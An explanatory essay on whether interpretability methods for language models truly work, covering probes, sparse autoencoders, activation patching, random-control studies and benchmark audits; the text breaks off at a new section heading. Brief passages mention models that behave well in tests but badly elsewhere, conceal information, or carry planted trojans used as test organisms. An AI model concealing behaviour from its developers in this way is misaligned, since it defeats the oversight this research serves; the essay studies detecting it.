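# The two main fears about interpretability progress: that methods look good without working, and that they fail on real problems

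## What interpretability claims, and the two fears about it

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers build a modern language model by running enormous amounts of text through a large network of simple arithmetic units, while a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every weight, but reading them doesn't explain how the model works. Interpretability researchers try to get from the weights to statements that a person can understand and check. Many of them work in AI safety, where they hope to catch a model that behaves well in every test its developers can think of but would behave badly somewhere else.

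There are two main fears about interpretability research. The first is that a finding is wrong about the model, or holds only for the examples researchers chose to show. The second is that a method that works on small models or constructed tasks will fail on real problems and on frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

### From text to activations

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers work on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the list at the last position into a score for every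 token in its vocabulary, and software picks a high-scoring token, here "Austin", as the next word. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, and concluded that the model uses both a memorised shortcut and the two-step route. The researchers had found groups of internal components that respond to Dallas, to Texas, to the idea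 of a capital, and so on. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" group, the Texas group hardly changed. They then ran a matching prompt about Oakland and noted which components were active for California. When they reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas components turned down and the California ones turned up, the model answered "Sacramento".

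The weakest claim in this finding is that some numbers inside the model carry the information "Texas" while it processes the sentence. The finding also includes the causal claim that the model uses those numbers to reach its answer, which needs different evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, stresses this difference between what a network encodes and what it uses. Lindsey and colleagues do not claim that language models reason in steps in general, though a reader is likely to conclude this. They call their cases existence proofs, report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe the published examples as successes and a biased sample.

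### The tools and their vocabulary

A *neuron* is a single computing unit in the network, with one activation value at each token position. Looking for a single neuron that represents Texas mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

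Researchers therefore speak of *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They often assume that each feature is a direction in the space of activations. *The Story So Far* (2026), an overview for lay readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an imaginary model of three neurons. If the model's average activations over many texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), the line from the origin to that point is a candidate for the "cat direction".

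A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and detects the property if the total exceeds a threshold. In symbols, the condition is *w · a + b* > 0, where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *−b* is the threshold. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so it can detect only properties that a researcher thought to look for.

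A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates the activations *a* as a sum, *a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b*. The *d*'s are directions from a large learned dictionary, the *f*'s are the strengths with which each direction is present, and *b* is a constant. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry will then match one concept. A person or another language model reads the texts on which an entry is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "Texas", but the training does not check that label. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE, with 30 million features, to replace the model's MLP layers. It reproduces those layers imperfectly, so they had to include error terms that nobody can interpret.

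*Activation patching* means copying activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher saves the activations at some point in the Oakland run, pastes them into the Dallas run at the same point, and checks whether the answer moves towards Sacramento. If it does, that location carries information that affects the answer. The researcher can repeat this across the network to assemble a *circuit*, a set of connected components that is supposed to carry out one task, such as the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. The activations *a* become *a + αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. A researcher might build one for flattery by comparing activations on flattering and unflattering replies, then subtract it in the hope of making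 the model blunter.

### Why the fears are separate

For the Dallas finding, the first fear would be that the "Texas" group stands for something else, or that the two-step route appears only on the published prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes several ways such a finding can go wrong. The result may be noise that another random seed or dataset would not reproduce. Even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit the network poorly. The researcher may have measured one thing and claimed another, as when a probe's success is taken as evidence that the network "computes" a concept. Finally, several incompatible explanations may fit the network equally well. More data from the same experiment will not solve this last problem, and "false" is not quite the right word for these explanations, since each passes the tests set for it. Large networks are prone to this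 problem because they often contain redundant routes, any one of which would be enough to produce the behaviour.

The second fear is partly about size and partly about the task. A technique that works on a very small network may not work on a frontier model, and a technique that works on a problem the researcher designed may not work on one that somebody needs to solve. A method can succeed on one count and fail on the other. The Dallas study used a commercial model, which is some reassurance about size, but it asked a constructed question whose answer everybody knew. An example from Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* shows the reverse. A hospital trains a classifier to spot pneumonia in chest x-rays, but all the x-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all the others from hospital B, so the classifier learns to tell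 the hospitals apart. A tool that exposed this would have solved a real problem, but its success would be very little evidence that it works on a language model thousands of times larger.

Neither fear implies the other. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (Marks, 2025) gives a deliberately silly example of a finding that is true but useless. In this imagined case, a rare numerical glitch makes the internal representation of the text "tough luck" in GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) 1.00001 times larger than it should be, with no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers could verify this to any standard of rigour and still have no use for it.

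That post also has an example of the opposite case, a useful tool whose usual explanation is wrong. Saliency maps are pictures meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier's decision. They looked convincing until researchers got equally convincing maps from an untrained network, which suggests that the technique was doing something like edge detection. But Marks adds in a footnote that Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard professor, told him of researchers who had used saliency maps to notice labels written inside some of their images, though Marks had not looked into it. If the anecdote is right, the maps helped people find a real flaw in their data even though the general account of what they show was wrong.

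### Who has voiced them

The first fear is older than most of the methods above. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, using pictures and single examples that make sense to people, and that this had already caused illusory progress in some cases.

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made this criticism most forcefully in a 2023 series of posts on interpretability for engineers. He argued that evaluating by intuition means treating hypotheses as conclusions. Suppose a technique generates the image that most activates a neuron in an image classifier, and the image looks like dogs. A reasonable guess is that the neuron detects dogs. If it also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, the guess is slightly better supported, but the neuron could still be doing something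 more complicated that correlates with dogs. Casper is impressed only when deleting the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, without making it worse at anything else.

Casper also thinks that relying on intuition harms the field over time. If researchers reward explanations for being easy to grasp, they will end up with methods that are good at explaining simple mechanisms. If everyone shows their best examples, the field will select methods for their best-case performance, but a safety tool has to work in the average or worst case. To avoid singling anyone out, he took all four papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers is a tiny sample, though he did not hand-pick them.

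Casper also had a version of the second fear. He thought researchers kept choosing tasks so simple that a person could guess the mechanism in advance, and then used a great deal of expert labour to confirm the guess. Nobody needs a neural network for such tasks, so success on them is weak evidence that the methods will work on tasks that do need one. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), he granted that exploratory science is valuable and should continue. But he said its value is indirect, and that it is hard to tell whether the field is making progress until somebody applies the knowledge. Benchmarks and applications give a noisy signal of that progress.

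Not everyone accepts that standard. Lindsey and colleagues write that qualitative investigations are ultimately the best way to judge a method, just as we judge a microscope by the discoveries made with it. This view has some merit, because researchers who don't yet know what their field's basic units are can hardly write good benchmarks for them. But discoveries are evidence that a method works only if people can tell them from artefacts, and the first fear is that they can't.

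Marks's answer is to put interpretability methods to use. His post names two worries, that insights are *illusory* and that they are *unimportant*. "Illusory" closely matches the first fear. "Unimportant" is a little different from the second, because a finding can be unimportant even on the model where it was found, whether or not it carries over to a larger one. It also covers insights that are real but far too small for the goal. Marks compares this to some neuroscientists' hope for a truth serum. Neuroscience has advanced a good deal, but as far as he knows (he disclaims any expertise), it hasn't produced one that works better than alcohol.

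He proposes that researchers show *downstream applications*, meaning tasks whose goals don't mention interpretability, in which their method beats rivals that don't use interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" does not, since only an interpretability method could succeed at it. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an unimportant one should make no difference, so a win is evidence against both fears. Applications also let researchers test a new kind of claim before anyone has invented the proper control for it, which usually happens some time after the claim appears.

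One of Marks's own projects shows that a method can succeed at a task while the explanation for its success remains in doubt. He and his coauthors wanted a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the labelled data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Their method, SHIFT, found internal units that seemed to relate to gender and removed them, and it beat the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that a simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies and then training an ordinary classifier, does about as well. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails, he worries that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion". Marks is also content with toy applications for this purpose, so his check, as he frames it, addresses the first fear more than the question of whether methods that work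 on constructed tasks also work on real ones.

By 2025 the complaint about usefulness had become public. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, and the team later turned towards *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of effort had failed to give insight into AI behaviour, and blamed a flawed founding assumption. Within the field, Barez, Haklay and colleagues describe mounting concern that much of the work has had no practical impact, and propose to judge it by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside interpretability research. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford answers the charge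 that interpretability is mere analysis by replying that the best techniques tend to be ones that people can use to improve models directly. He takes the charge that it has not led to major innovations more seriously.

### Five kinds of test

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and it found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted emotion. A *random control* checks interpretability methods for similar false results by running the whole analysis on a network with random weights, or with a dictionary that has learned nothing, to measure the score that chance gives. Several popular methods have produced respectable-looking explanations under these conditions. The control addresses only the first fear, and *The Dead Salmons of AI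 Interpretability* calls it a low bar. It can expose an explanation that doesn't depend on what the network learned, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong, because a trained network can encode a property that it never uses. Milder controls, which scramble one block of layers or use a half-trained copy of the model, help locate where in the network and when in training a property arises.

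*Held-out prediction* is a test that guards against cherry-picking. Someone writes down what a feature or circuit does, then predicts what will happen on inputs that were not used to form the explanation. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a 2026 example of the attitude behind this test. A language model investigates why another model behaved as it did and writes an explanation. The explanation is often compelling, but the researchers don't treat it as ground truth. They score only claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and they check each claim by making the edit. Successful predictions are good evidence against the first fear, but a shrewd observer can often predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Predictions based on a claim about internal mechanism should therefore be more accurate than those of someone who has seen only the text.

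A held-out prediction can still rest on a correlation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it; an internal pattern might record the model's answer without helping to produce it. This is the reason for testing *interventions with specific predicted effects*, such as the swap from Texas to California. The predicted effect has to be specific because almost any large disturbance will stop a model from answering "Austin", while very few will make it answer "Sacramento". The prediction also has to come first, and Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects. Even so, they warn that some of the agreement is trivial because their procedure holds part of the network at the edited values, and they put most weight on changes in the model's final output.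 An intervention can also make an important component look unimportant, because a backup route may keep the behaviour going after the component is deleted. This test again addresses the first fear, and it doesn't show whether the same edit would work on a larger model or help with a real problem.

Ordinary models come with no answer key for checking what a method finds. Researchers can create one, called planted ground truth, by deliberately training a flaw into a model. They then test whether a method finds it. The flaw may be a trojan, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, and Casper helped build a benchmark of this kind. A model given a known flaw for such tests is called a *model organism*. These tests are relevant to both fears because they show whether a method's output is correct and they resemble the job safety researchers want done, which is finding problems that normal testing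 misses. They don't show whether naturally occurring flaws resemble the planted ones.

The last test compares the method with *the best black-box method on a real task*. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. A white-box method also uses its activations or weights. The *baselines*, or methods used for comparison, should also include any simple technique that requires no understanding of the internals. For a method meant to make a model more honest, Marks would include telling the model to be honest, showing it examples of honesty, and training it further on the same data. If the task is real and the model is large, this is the most direct test of the second fear. It also offers some protection against the first, but, as SHIFT shows, a useful method may not work the way its inventors think.

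Whether interpretability beats ordinary training can depend on the choice of task. Marks offers a rule of thumb in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*: when a problem is obvious in a model's output, ordinary training will usually fix it, and interpretability has little chance of doing better. He expects white-box methods to be useful when behaviour doesn't reveal the problem, as with a model that conceals information, or two models that behave identically on every input anyone can think to try, though only one is safe. If interpretability loses to training on flattery or another visible fault, that is therefore weaker evidence about these hidden cases than it seems. Unfortunately, the hidden cases are also where researchers are least likely to have the right answers they need to score any method.

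## Sparse autoencoders compared with random controls

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so researchers can't directly check whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is correct. They score it in other ways, such as by how well a label predicts the texts on which a dictionary entry is active. Since 2025, several groups have tested what scores they get from a model that has learned nothing, or from a dictionary of random directions. These scores were often nearly as good, which is a problem for one of the field's most popular methods.

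### From activations to labels

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations *a* at one token position and computes a strength for every dictionary entry:

*f* = ReLU(*Wa* + *c*)

*W* contains a row of weights for each entry, *c* contains a constant for each entry, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An entry is therefore off unless its total comes out positive. The decoder then computes the familiar sum, *â* = *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + *b*. So the encoder determines when an entry is active, and the decoder determines what the entry contributes to the reconstruction *â*. Training adjusts both to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over a huge sample of activations:

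‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of strength. Suppose switching on an entry at strength 2 would cut the squared error by 0.3. If λ is 0.2, the sparsity term would rise by 0.4, so the loss is lower when the entry stays off. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the sparsity term just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

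Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest entries at each position. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of positions, so some positions keep more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

Training doesn't check the labels, so researchers have to score them separately. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that did much to popularise SAEs, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. For each entry, they showed the language model Claude some tokens on which the entry was active and asked for an explanation. Claude then used only that explanation to predict how active the entry would be on 540 unseen tokens. The entry's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and true activity.

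Later groups mostly use a version that takes less compute, in which a language model reads the label and predicts which texts in a set will activate the entry. The score is the model's accuracy, so random guessing scores 0.5 when half of the texts activate the entry. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, objects that such scores make it hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the entry. A clumsy label can give a clear entry a low score. A high score shows only that the label predicts when the entry is active, not whether the model being studied uses the entry's direction.

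### Eight hundred good examples from nothing

Large dictionaries make cherry-picking easy. If an SAE had 16,000 meaningless entries, and 5% of them (a figure invented for this example) happened to look meaningful when someone read the texts that activate them most, 800 entries would look good. A paper with room for 20 examples could take them all from those 800 without faking anything. Readers who see 20 good examples can't tell whether they came from this dictionary or from one where nearly every entry is meaningful.

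Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing entries at random. In a sample of 200, they should find about 10 good ones in the meaningless dictionary and far more in a useful one. Bricken and colleagues took a similar approach. They say they cherry-picked the entries they examine most closely, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and an encoding called base64, because these are easy to analyse. But one of the team also scored a sample of entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the SAE entries and 0 for the neurons, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample included texts that activated an entry only weakly, because a muddled unit often looks clean on the texts that activate it most strongly.

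Random sampling gives an honest average, but it can't show how high the average would be if there were nothing to find.

### Earlier random controls

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) warn about the same arithmetic in their dead salmon study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They point out that a typical brain scan contains 130,000 voxels, the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely appearing active, a scan of a dead fish will produce 130 false alarms on average. No active regions remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. People still cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. *Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on images in neuroscience, calls this a misreading, since Bennett and colleagues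 were arguing for one extra step in the analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that this correction won't be enough for neural networks. In its experiment, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe trained on the activations told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is possible because a random network scrambles its input but preserves some of the information about the words. A result on a trained network can therefore be far above chance and still no better than the same result on an untrained one.

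Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps against random controls in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of image classifiers, either all together or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a simple model such as *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*, a map of the model's sensitivity to each input would show *w₁* and *w₂*, so changing the weights should change the map. In a second test, they trained classifiers on shuffled labels. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on what the model had learned.

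*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes a random control depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, so it was known where a good map should point. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images, because it highlighted the relevant object and the maps from a random network looked different. A method's failure on a random control can therefore be due to the test as much as the method.

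In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their own SAE with a random control. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a new SAE on the result. Many of the new SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of recognisable contexts, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the text alone supplies. They judged this by eye, though the automatic scores also separated the random model from the trained one.

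On larger models, automated interpretability scores often don't distinguish sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a real model from SAEs trained on a randomised copy. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and others were the models before any training. The researchers sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had a language model label and score them. The scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model, but the smallest model still showed a clear gap. In another control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and the scores fell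 almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself may explain this. Most words are rare, and a rare word tends to have a specific meaning, so text already has the sparse structure that an SAE is designed to find. A random network may preserve that structure. An entry that fires only on the word "nature" is easy to label and scores highly, even though the network has learned nothing about nature.

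Heap and colleagues also found a measure that distinguishes the trained model from the random ones: how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained model, this spread grows from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, the entries mostly stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. They also cite an exception from earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't correspond to rare tokens as concepts in language often do.

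### Random dictionaries on trained models

Heap and colleagues randomised the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They built three baselines:

- The *Frozen Decoder* has random directions *d* that never change. Training can adjust only the encoder and the constants.
- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* also starts with random directions, and training may move them, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they began (an angle of about 37 degrees).
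- The *Frozen Encoder* has random encoder weights that never change. Training can adjust the threshold at which each entry switches on, and the directions.

The team trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The main experiments used BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the traditional ReLU design. A smaller experiment with TopK gave similar results.

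In the main results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Interpretability is the labelling score, averaged over 200 randomly chosen entries. For sparse probing, the researchers pick the single entry that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative product reviews, and measure how accurately a probe can classify texts using that entry alone.

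Causal editing tests whether editing the entries can change one fact without changing others. The test runs the model on "Paris" and replaces some of the entries' strengths with those from "Tokyo", using a search to choose which ones. The model should then give Japan as the country of Paris but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

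Each headline number comes from whichever baseline did best on that test, so no single random dictionary matched the trained SAE across the board. The fuller results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs, show this:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
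| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The trained SAE scores much higher on it than the two fully frozen versions. The Frozen Decoder does well on probing but badly on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Gemma's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is far higher than chance would produce. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least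 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out close alignment but not a similarity of 0.6 reached through training. They also observed that after 5% of training, an ordinary SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, out of an eventual 0.86, while most of its directions had hardly moved. The Soft-Frozen Decoder may therefore be closer to an SAE that stopped training early than to one that learned nothing.

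The Frozen Encoder is a harsher control for the labelling score, since random weights determine which texts activate each entry. About 30% of its entries scored above 0.7, a modest result next to the trained SAE's average of 0.90. But in a dictionary with 73,728 entries, 30% would be about 22,000, which is plenty to cherry-pick from.

Sparse probing cherry-picks by design, because it searches the whole dictionary for the best entry. As Korznikov and colleagues note, some of tens of thousands of entries will match a concept by luck. The editing test has a different weakness on the other two layers, where the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and most baselines scored about 0.49 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve everything else perfectly without changing the target at all. Similar scores at that level mostly show that the trained SAEs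 could hardly do the task either.

### A test with known features

In its other evaluation, the same team generated artificial activations from known features so it could check the SAEs' results. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The team trained four types of SAE, each set to the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted how many of the true directions each one found.

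When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3 with a similarity of at least 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a second test, some features were common and most were rare, which is closer to what happens in real models. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

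This result is more worrying for SAEs than the frozen baselines are, because the SAEs missed features that were certainly there. But the setup is artificial, since the invented features occur independently while real ones come in clusters. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained version as the other designs' frozen versions did to theirs. So it isn't clear how well the recovery rates carry over to language models.

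### How far the scores can be trusted

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection that most of these scores come from. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores of SAEs during training, and compared some of the scores with the truth on artificial data.

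Two tests did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal is a benchmark based on SHIFT, Marks's method for removing gender from a classifier of professions. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At larger settings, better SAEs got worse scores. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures whether deleting entries damages one concept without damaging related ones, tended to give SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. Chanin recommends that people stop using both. Korznikov and colleagues used neither test, so these failures don't undermine their results.

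The repeated runs give a rough idea of which gaps in the frozen-baseline study are real. Chanin estimates the smallest difference between two single runs that a researcher can trust:

| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Headline gap, trained minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Sparse probing (one entry) | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | −0.01 |

By this measure, the trained SAE's lead in interpretability is probably real, but its lead in probing is too small to establish from a single run. The baseline's 0.01 lead in editing also looks real, but Chanin's figure covers only the noise from repeating the test on one SAE. When Korznikov and colleagues retrained their SAEs from new seeds, the editing scores varied by 0.04 or 0.05, several times the baseline's lead.

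Chanin's results on artificial data partly support sparse probing. Its scores rose with the true quality of the dictionary, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for features the SAE had room to learn. But at one common setting, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on single features, although their true quality varied considerably. The best test in the audit was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but it still separated variants of the same design poorly. Chanin couldn't check the tests of interpretability and causal editing against the truth, because one needs real text and the other needs a real language model.

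Two papers from September 2026 add to the doubts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs for image models and found that the usual measures correlated neither with one another nor with a labelling score validated on human users. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an entry stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, common entries were stable, but rare ones often vanished. Raising the number of active entries from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but reduced the share of rare entries that survived rewording from 65% to 50%. Some rare entries may legitimately track wording, so not every loss is a fault, but choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would still have meant picking the less stable one.

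### Do SAEs learn nothing, or can the scores not tell?

SAEs may learn a good deal, even though the standard scores can't show it. The data support this reading of the results much better than the alternative, that SAEs learn nothing and the labels describe patterns that aren't there.

Korznikov and colleagues' own statistics show that trained SAEs beat the frozen versions significantly on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. If there were no real differences, about 3 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons would be significant by chance, but 41 were. With only three training runs per SAE, the other 19 are weak evidence that the scores are equal. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues similarly changed their paper's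 title from *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* to one that criticizes the metrics.

Defenders of SAEs can also say that the random versions had some content. Heap and colleagues concede that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might be describing it correctly. The SAEs with frozen dictionaries worked on the activations of a fully trained model, and training could still adjust half of each SAE, so one would expect them to find something.

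The best defence of SAEs comes from the effects their entries have later in the network. An SAE trains only on the activations of one layer, not on what the rest of the model does with them. Bricken and colleagues argue that if an entry has sensible effects on the output, this must be a fact about the model. When they fixed the Arabic entry at a high strength, the model's text matched the label, and when they switched it off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. The causal editing results weaken this argument somewhat, since random directions can also support edits. But that test searches for a set of entries that together produce the edit, which is much easier than getting the predicted effect from one entry labelled in advance. Neither random-control study ran the single-entry test. Bricken and colleagues ran it on a one-layer model, where an entry's effect on the output is almost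 linear, and they acknowledge that this makes their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

Another possible defence of SAEs is that entries mean something in groups, even if single entries don't. Korznikov and colleagues reply that this would still undermine the main uses of SAEs, because people label, steer and delete entries one at a time. When they repeated the probing test with the five best entries together, they found that the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by 3–8%, which they consider marginal.

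None of this shows that SAEs are useful, which depends on how they compare with simpler tools such as linear probes. For the first fear, this means that a high average labelling score is poor evidence that a dictionary describes what the model learned. The evidence is stronger for an individual entry whose effects have been checked, but most entries in most dictionaries have never been checked this way.

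### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. In symbols, the quality of an explanation *e* is its average error over the questions *q*,

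*L(e)* = average of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer to *q* according to *e*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. For the Arabic entry, the questions might be whether it is active on a new text and how the next-token scores change when someone switches it off. The allowed explanations might be short verbal labels.

The researchers would then report the remaining error and whether another label, such as "text in a non-Latin alphabet", does equally well. If it does, they should report both labels. They would also report how much the result varies between training runs, which can be a lot. Chanin cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. The Arabic entry seems more stable, since Bricken and colleagues found a close match in a second model trained from a different seed,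 with a correlation of 0.91 between the two entries' activity.

Finally, the researchers would name the alternatives they have ruled out, for instance that an SAE on a randomised model would score as well. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a conventional significance test, because a real model that was no different from the copies would beat all twenty by luck only 1 time in 21, just under 5%. According to the proposal, such controls need not take much computation, and this is true for many methods. SAEs are harder because each randomised copy needs a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours of GPU time for each of theirs, so twenty would take ten days on one GPU, for a single layer of a small model. They recommend a more modest set of checks: training the three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE, using several seeds where possible, and examining the gap on each test separately.

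One objection to the proposal is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. Its proponents answer that many of the better methods so far, including random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. A researcher can browse a dictionary for ideas without a control, but needs one to report that the model represents Arabic script with a particular direction.

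## An activation patch that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes interventions that have the predicted effect through a route the model hardly uses on ordinary text. So the first fear, that methods look good without working, applies to interventions too, although they gave the best evidence for individual SAE entries and seem to guard against this problem better than any correlation could.

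### Patching the order of two names

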